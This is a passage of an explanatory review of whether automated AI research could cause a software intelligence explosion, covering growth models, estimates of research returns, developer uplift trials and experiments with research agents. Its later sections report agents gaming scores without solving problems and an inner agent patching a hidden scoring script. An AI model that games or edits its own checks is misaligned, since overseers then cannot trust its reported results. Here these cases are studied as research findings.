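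Suppose AI becomes far more efficient, but its capability stalls at 90% of research tasks. The chips finish their share almost instantly, and the people doing the other 10% set the pace. If research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can never exceed ten times what the human staff could produce alone. The limit is higher if the company can partly work around the slow tasks. It rises to a hundred times if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another, is 0.5 rather than zero. Either would be a huge one-off gain, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so the human share of tasks has to keep shrinking, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, to sustain progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the part of an activity that hasn't changed dominates the cost as the rest gets cheaper.

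Progress can also slow in the opposite, less familiar case, where AI learns to do more and more of the tasks but gets no more efficient. Suppose a company has a staff of 100 and chips that do as much work as 1,000 people. Its total supply of labour is 1,100 however many tasks the AI can do, because each new skill only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI researchers, and without them the population is constant. Under Jones's equation, growth then slows, just as it does with a constant staff of people.

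The two conditions use λ and β from Jones's equation, with A now standing for the level of AI technology in general. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1. Progress accelerates if both of these hold:

efficiency: λη / β > 1

capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

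The efficiency condition is again r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI on tasks it can already do. The capability condition gets harder to meet as σ falls towards zero, because a company depends more on its remaining human tasks when it can't work around them. In the long run, the smaller ratio determines whether growth speeds up or slows, so an efficiency ratio of 0.9 means slowing growth even if the capability ratio is 5.

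Unlike Eth and Davidson's model, Tadepalli's does not require full automation for progress to speed up. The human share of tasks never reaches zero, and the outcome depends on how quickly it approaches zero. This makes the theory easier to test, since researchers can observe the speed of automation now. Tadepalli's calibration puts efficiency much closer than capability to the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that fades.

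In the model, doing a task better counts as an efficiency gain, so the students can still outdo Radford within a single task if there are enough of them. Tadepalli admits this but considers it easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue. It also omits the compute that AI researchers need for experiments, including only the compute that runs them.

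### Loops between sectors and between developers

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI software as part of the wider economy rather than as a closed system. In its model, research or automation in one sector can make research in another more productive. For instance, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

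Loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. Cunningham and colleagues work out a version that adds the strengths of three loops: the software loop, a loop in which better AI earns money that buys training compute and data, and a loop in which the money buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. With invented strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the software loop alone falls well short of the threshold of 1, but the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The loops through money don't have to involve the whole economy. They operate whenever a single AI company earns revenue from a better model and spends it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens.

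Including chips makes acceleration more likely in theory but slows it by tying part of it to hardware improvements. Chan and colleagues note that these usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, complete automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors still led to a singularity within six years.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. If several companies learn from each other, the field as a whole can be above 1 even if each company alone is below 1.

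Suppose three companies are equally capable, and an improvement at one leads to further improvements there worth 0.6 of the original in the next cycle. If the rivals copy nothing, the effects run 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2.5. If each of the two rivals copies enough to gain another 0.25, the next cycle brings 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 across the three companies, and the effects grow by 10% every cycle.

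If sharing matters this much, studying one company at a time could miss an acceleration of the whole field, and secrecy between companies would slow that acceleration. The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the example, because rivals often discover the same thing independently and then gain nothing from copying it. The reproduction number is hard to infer from the speed of progress. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, research can cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible, and can also move fast without crossing it.

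### Experiments, retraining and the last tasks

The most serious theoretical objection is that AI systems doing research need chips for experiments as well as to run themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. But they would all share a fixed stock of chips for experiments. If ideas and experiments are strong complements, most of these researchers would spend their time waiting for chips to test their ideas.

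More efficient algorithms don't necessarily let a company run more useful experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the company's largest model. A method that doubles efficiency halves the compute needed for the old experiment, but it also lets the company train a model that is twice as large in effective terms, and testing ideas for that model takes an experiment twice as large. The company can then run as many useful experiments a month as before. The limited evidence that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow with the largest models in this way.

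Small experiments may be able to replace large ones. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a big AI workforce could look for better ways to do this. It could also move towards ideas that need little or no compute to test. But some of the most valuable ideas help little at small scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little, so developers might have passed it over after a small trial. The main question is how well small experiments predict large ones, and theory can't settle it.

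Retraining is a more limited problem. Training a leading model can take three months or more, while the sixth doubling in the r = 2 example takes only two months. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to finish training sooner. But if a company uses a doubling of training efficiency to halve the length of the run, it gets the same model earlier rather than a better one.

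As Ord recounts, Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep speeding up their own training, but didn't suggest that this could continue indefinitely. At some point the time per model would stop falling. This rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be extremely fast. If each round of improvement took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would increase about 4,000-fold in a year.

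Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning can partly replace this text, but it is better suited to AI research, where an agent can change some code and measure the result, than to biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

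Under Tadepalli's capability condition, the tasks that AI can't yet do hold up progress only if automation is slower than a numerical threshold. Davidson and colleagues similarly find, for many sectors, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Both results assume that AI continues to automate the remaining tasks. That assumption would fail if a few tasks resisted automation for decades, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

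Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely outcome of uneven progress is a series of "growth spurts". If training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total only to $50.5 million, and no further improvement can bring it below $50 million. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, even the best programmer can only double its speed. AI will probably help most with making a finished model run faster, which is cheap to check, and least with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Early in a spurt, progress would really accelerate and would meet the condition for sustaining itself. The acceleration would stall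 once the easy gains ran out, unless AI had by then started to speed up the other process too.

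## Estimating the strength of the loop from past data

Researchers have tried to estimate r from AI's recent history by comparing how fast efficiency has improved with how fast AI companies have added researchers. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2. This range includes 1, the threshold r must exceed for growth to accelerate, so small differences in the data determine whether the models predict acceleration or fading.

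### Dividing one growth rate by another

If efficiency and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates, then in Jones's equation the extra researchers must be just offsetting the harder ideas, and r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and that the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. So:

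r = 1.33 / 1.24 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling the loop needs to sustain itself. If r, the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort, were about 6% lower, progress would no longer accelerate.

The staff figure comes from OpenAI's headcount and the combined headcount of AI companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Other measures of research input give very different values of r. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of more than 4. Counting the compute that companies use for experiments as an input would lower r to 0.8, because compute takes about two thirds of research spending and has grown faster than staff, so total inputs would have grown about 3.2-fold a year.

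Earlier estimates vary just as widely. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09). An estimate for computer chess was 0.83. Only the language-model interval lies wholly above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's values held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

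### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ tenfold

The 2.5-fold figure for efficiency is an average of four estimates that Tadepalli takes from other researchers. All four measure how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this in 2022 for ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Anson Ho and colleagues did it in 2024 for predicting text, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues published two estimates in 2025. One uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other comes from retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations.

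| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | r if staff grows 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, from prices | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Ho and colleagues, predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, recognising images | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from retraining, without gains that depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Only the price-based estimate concerns the compute needed to run a finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Tadepalli therefore gives it half the weight and the other three a sixth each. But it covers a small set of models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Unadjusted prices are a much worse guide. They have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, partly because developers can spend more compute on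 training a model to make it cheaper to run.

The tenfold gap between the estimates arises because the lowest one excludes efficiency gains that depend on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on compute, and only the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Counting the whole gain gives growth of about 2.2-fold a year and an r of 0.93, close to the other estimates. The studies therefore roughly agree on how much efficiency rose.

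Some of the efficiency gains that grow with scale should count in an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If developers invent the design while their runs are small, most of the fourfold gain arrives only as they add compute, so an explosion without new chips would not repeat it. If their runs are already large, they get the whole gain at once.

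Davidson concludes that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for an explosion, but probably not by much, because he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much. This reasoning doesn't apply to published estimates that span a decade, during which the compute used for the most notable models grew more than a million-fold.

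### From time horizons to automated research

Tadepalli's capability condition requires an estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks, but no public list of those tasks exists. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. When the horizon grows, AI takes over the tasks whose lengths fall between the old horizon and the new one. The amount of work it takes over depends on how researchers divide their hours between short and long tasks.

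For tasks above a few hours, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work that only people can still do. Fitting this curve to METR's tasks puts that fraction at about 60%. Going from an eight-hour to a 16-hour horizon would automate 60% of the remaining work, and going from 16 to 32 hours would automate 60% of what was left after that.

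The rest is arithmetic:

- METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year.
- Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute, which an explosion with a fixed stock of chips could not draw on. That leaves about 1.3 doublings a year.
- At 60% per doubling, the human share of the work shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 a year.
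- The human share sets a ceiling on research output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the ceiling rises about 20-fold a year, or 4.3 doublings.
- Dividing by the 1.24 doublings of staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

Much of this depends on 15 tasks, the only ones in METR's suite that are longer than four hours and have measured human completion times. The longest took 18.5 hours, so the shape of the curve for projects of weeks or months is a guess. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four adds 12 tasks and cuts the fraction of remaining work that each doubling of the horizon automates from 60% to 30%. After an eightfold increase in the horizon, people would then still do 34% of their original share of the work, instead of 7%. Capability returns would drop to about 1.4, and would fall below 1 if the horizon also returned to its longer-run doubling time of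 196 days.

METR wrote its tasks as tests, so their lengths may not match those of real research work. Tadepalli also applied the curve to 246 real issues from open-source software projects, where each doubling would automate about 73% of the remaining work. But the study that collected those issues had asked developers for ones that would take two hours at most, which excluded most of the long tasks that matter here.

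The horizon itself is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. In research inside OpenAI, the longest tasks that models could complete without human help 80% of the time would take a human only about 15 minutes, averaged over the first seven months of 2026. A short horizon wouldn't affect Tadepalli's calculation, which uses only the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, capability returns fall below 1 if the horizon takes more than about 15 months to double.

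### An explosion in 49% of simulated draws

All six inputs to the calculation are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew a random value for each from a range that reflects the published evidence, computed both ratios, and repeated this 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
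| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion needs both ratios above 1, which happened in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the last 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the choice of ranges. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

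Learning the true rate of efficiency progress alone would, on average, remove 45% of the variance in the outcome. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the remainder comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

Even this probably understates how much depends on efficiency. Tadepalli sets the width of the range by averaging the uncertainty within each of the four estimates, ignoring the differences between them. The resulting range, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, is well above the lowest estimate of 1.1-fold. If that estimate were right, efficiency returns would be 0.1 and the model would not produce an explosion, but almost none of the 200,000 draws cover this case. The same estimate also lowers the average. If it were dropped and its weight split between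 the text and image estimates, efficiency returns would be about 1.2.

### Researchers and chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. If the elasticity is above 1, a company with enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is zero, extra researchers are useless without more chips.

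Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and chance can't explain the gap between the two.

The results differ because the price of compute falls in one version and rises in the other. The price of an hour of computing has fallen by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, they appear to substitute readily between the two. But the compute used for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the price of an experiment whose compute grows at the same rate has roughly tripled every year. An elasticity near zero means that companies didn't cut back on such experiments relative to staff as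 the price rose, which is what we would expect if they had no substitute.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which more data of the same kind wouldn't settle. If small experiments can't, the loop would stall for lack of chips even with Tadepalli's efficiency returns well above 1.

### Naam's weaker loop

Naam reached a much lower estimate in September 2026. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, the present strength would be about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an improvement of 10% leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%.

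Naam relies heavily on the weak connection between how much AI companies use AI and how much research they get done. He cites OpenAI figures showing that, compared with 2025, researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This gives a rough check on his range. A 124-fold increase is about seven doublings and a 1.6-fold increase is about two thirds of one, so each doubling of tokens went with about a tenth of a doubling in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' formula multiplies that ratio by the returns to research, so if returns are between 1 and 2, the strength of the loop is 0.1 to 0.2.

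The check is crude because it treats tokens as a measure of AI labour and every experiment as equally valuable, though better models may have helped researchers choose better experiments. As Naam notes, nobody ran a controlled comparison by having the researchers go back to an older model. He later called the five-to-ten range a tentative calibration. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remained agnostic because the case depends on many assumptions. METR researchers describe the values they suggested with Cunningham and colleagues as very loose. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

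Much of the gap between Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 and Tadepalli's 1.07 exists because they measure different things. Naam estimates the strength of the loop today, while people still do a large part of the research and slow down the rest. Tadepalli's ratios describe the strength the loop is heading towards as the human share of tasks shrinks to zero. The two estimates are compatible, since a loop could be at 0.15 now and pass 1 later.

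The main disagreement is about what happens when AI does nearly everything. In Tadepalli's model, as in Jones's, each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks adding AI researchers brings logarithmic returns or worse, meaning each doubling adds at most a fixed amount.

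Suppose the AI workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles, and each doubling of efficiency takes 40% more research than the last. The research needed per doubling goes from 10 units to 14, 20 and 27. With logarithmic returns to workforce size, monthly research output might go from 10 units to 11, 12 and 13. The first doubling takes one month, the fourth takes more than two, and later ones take even longer. If output doubled along with the workforce, the fourth doubling would take about ten days.

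According to Naam, those who expect an explosion assume far better returns than this. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. He calculates that Chan and colleagues assume a doubling of research labour raises the rate of software improvement about 2.6 times. His own evidence comes from experiments in which teams of AI agents worked on hard problems and the gains from adding agents flattened quickly. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but that alone doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

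Naam's evidence is strongest for cases where many copies of one model work on a single hard problem. He accepts that more agents can get through many separate problems faster, and much of AI research consists of separate problems, such as speeding up a piece of code or testing a change to a training method. Whether the returns look more like Tadepalli's or Naam's therefore depends on how much AI progress comes from many such gains rather than from a few conceptual breakthroughs.

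### People's returns and machines' returns

All these estimates of r come from a period when people did most of the research. Tadepalli's division depends on this, because growth in staff approximates growth in research labour only if AI contributed little. The estimates may not apply when machines do most of the research, and it isn't obvious whether they would be too high or too low.

Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people did because, as Salvaggio points out, they have the same training. But copies can pass on what they learn far more completely than people can, and a company doesn't have to recruit them or wait for them to settle in. AI might also become better than any person at choosing what to work on.

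Another problem is how far the estimates must be extrapolated. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The data on AI companies' staff cover only a few doublings, and a value of r that fits them could change long before the workforce has grown 100-fold.

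Past data also don't separate the contribution of researchers from that of chips. AI companies' computing power grew faster than their staff over the same years, and experiments on those chips produced some of the improvements that are attributed to researchers when the improvements are simply divided by staff growth. In a software explosion the stock of chips would be constant, so the returns to labour alone could be lower than the estimates suggest. Tadepalli also divides efficiency gains from as far back as 2012 by staff growth measured mostly since late 2022, so the time periods don't match.

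AI companies already have some of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring each company to report how it divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the headcounts in the denominator with a closer measure of research effort. They still wouldn't show what a company could achieve with a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips, because no company has yet been in that position.

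## Experiments on AI doing or assisting research

Experiments can show how well AI does research, which data from years when people did most of the research can't. Some experiments give people AI tools and measure uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. Others give AI agents a research problem to work on without human help. A good result in one kind of experiment doesn't imply a good result in the other, since a tool can save a researcher hours every day and still be unable to finish a project by itself.

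### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known uplift experiment in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Listing the tasks beforehand matters because people with AI may write longer code or split one job into three, which raises counts of lines or tasks without getting more done. When the programmers could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

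Across 246 tasks, AI made programmers take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size. The slowdown was worse on the tasks the programmers knew best, so someone new to a project might well have gained from the same tools.

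The models in that trial are now long out of date, but the gap between what people believed and what METR measured still matters, because much of the evidence on uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI never entered the trial.

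Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they held back certain tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding any task that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI makes no difference to nine that take two hours each but cuts the other from 20 hours to two. AI then saves 18 hours out of 38, or 47%, but the measured saving is zero if the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial.

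METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. And people who use agents often work on something else while the agent runs, so the hours they report for a single task are no longer a good measure of how long it took.

METR could pay more for a short, intense experiment, or set the tasks itself. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop participants from holding back individual tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. All of these designs need some people to work without AI, who become harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful.

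Surveys avoid the problem, but they again rely on what people believe about their gains, which may differ from what measurements show. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The two differ because people use AI to do things that weren't worth the time before. A researcher might build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week, but it might hardly benefit the project. Value is the better measure for the feedback loop in AI research.

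Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Agents with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do research without a human researcher. The team, from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent worked on each question, and a researcher who had spent months on the original paper then graded the result like a conference submission.

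One problem was to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that developers can adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

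Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments, and web access. The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Before the experiment, twelve of the team's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

The engineering went better than those collaborators had expected. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people fixed only one software bug. Nine of the collaborators had thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

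The agents also began with good ideas, which the graders found similar to their own early ones. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model were useless for the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that all others would fail.

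Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and filled in a conference review form. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to favorable reviews of early drafts from a more lenient outside tool. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half their money unspent.

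To check whether the model or its software had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did, however, find a real set of shifting data. Otherwise the result was much the same, as its experiments were too small to support a conclusion and it contributed nothing new.

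Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the core team have also said publicly that runaway self-improvement isn't imminent, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper and had no way to report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. A shortage of time or money is a less likely explanation, given how much the agents left unused. The range of models tested is a more serious limitation. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic restricts its abilities in advanced AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

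Agents stop early in other fields too. In preliminary runs for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, agents often ended the session without a complete submission.

### Agents with a score to raise

Anthropic's researchers got a very different result from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Success has a precise measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

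PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

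The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 110 hours, while the agents put in 800. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit results for scoring as often as they liked. The models were also small enough to train in less than two hours, so an agent could learn from many attempts a week. Still, an hour of an agent's work cost $22, and a company choosing between agents and researchers may not care that the comparison was uneven.

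People also chose where the agents should look. The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different general direction to start from. Without this, they soon settled on a few kinds of method and their scores rose more slowly. This supports Salvaggio's worry that copies of one model bring little variety to a search for ideas.

The high score carried over only partly to other problems. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

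In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the relevant tests. For deception it averaged 85%, while the proposals of six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

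One part of that experiment comes closer to AI improving AI. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. As far as these tests can measure, the weaker model did a useful part of the work of finishing the stronger one. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

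Most of the methods weren't new. For flattery, 98% of Claude's proposals used one published technique, which Claude refined over many rounds. Such refinement is ordinary, valuable research work, but it is much closer to tuning a method than to choosing a research question.

### A program that rewrites a research agent

In both Anthropic experiments, the agents that did the research stayed the same from start to finish. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, has tried to make the agent itself improve. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe its program, AIDE2, which has an outer agent and an inner one. Each round has four steps:

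1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one.
2. The new version works through a fixed set of tasks, such as training a model or finding a good solution to a scheduling puzzle. It has a fixed budget for each task and sees a score after every attempt.
3. It chooses one solution per task, and the program marks these on data that the inner agent never sees.
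4. The average of the hidden marks is the version's grade. If this beats the best grade so far, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

The hidden data make it harder for a version to be kept just because it exploits the visible score, and the fixed budget prevents a version from outscoring others just by using more resources.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the program kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The original inner agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version spread its attempts over five strategies, and every five steps it reworked the best solution using a different strategy. It also read a short summary of its past work instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

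These changes helped on tasks that weren't used to select them. The final version matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The inner agent also gamed its score less often, in about 12 of 38 test cases compared with 21 at the start, though AIDE2 hadn't selected for that.

AIDE2 changed only the code around the inner agent's model. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash throughout, and people at Weco had chosen the tasks, the budgets and the rule for keeping a rewrite. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, though the system could affect part of the test. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed, and the final version of the inner agent included a patch that repaired it.

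The outer agent also stayed the same. It was Weco's production agent, which edited each accepted rewrite in turn but was never replaced by one. For gains to compound, a better research agent also has to be better at improving research agents. Weco tested this by putting an improved version in the outer role for three runs of 50 rounds. The average final grade was 0.780, against 0.782 for three runs with the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say more runs would cost too much.

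The main run showed no sign of acceleration either. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half, though seven rewrites are too few to show that progress was slowing. Acceleration would have been surprising because the same outer agent did all the rewriting.

Similar systems allow one or another of the fixed parts to change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) removes the separate outer agent, so a single agent edits its own code. *SIA-W* changes the model's weights as well as the surrounding code, and scored 16 percentage points higher on a legal benchmark than changing the code alone. Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see hand-written rules at the outer level as a basic limit on how fast such systems can improve.

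The test may be the hardest part to let change. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The Cambridge team and its partners therefore let the tests develop along with the agents. This removes one limit on improvement, but it again raises Zittrain's question of what standard makes a successor "better".

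### How much an automatic score explains

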